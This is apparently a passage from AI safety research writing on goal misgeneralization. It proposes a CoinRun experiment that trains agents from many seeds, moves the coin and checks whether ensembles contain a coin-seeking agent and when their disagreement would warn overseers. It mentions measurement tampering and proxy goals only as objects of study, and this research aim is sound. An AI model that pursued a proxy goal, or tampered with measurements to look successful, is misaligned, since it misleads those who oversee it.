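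Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an ensemble of agents or reward models contains the intended goal when another goal fits the training data equally well. The closest evidence is indirect. ACE could separate real outcomes from tampered measurements, but it used classifiers trained to disagree. The reward-model experiments found errors that all ensemble members shared, but features such as length did not perfectly match people's preferences in the training data.

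CoinRun would be convenient for this measurement. A researcher could train many agents from different seeds with the coin always at the end of the level, then move the coin and record which goal each agent follows. Going to the end appears easier to learn than finding the coin, and the experiments with planted features suggest that most agents might learn the easier goal. If only 2% of runs produced a coin-seeking agent, an ensemble of five would contain no such agent about 90% of the time.

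The researcher would also need to record when the agents disagree. If the coin is halfway along a level, an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end may both move right until they reach the coin, so an ensemble containing both might give no warning before then.
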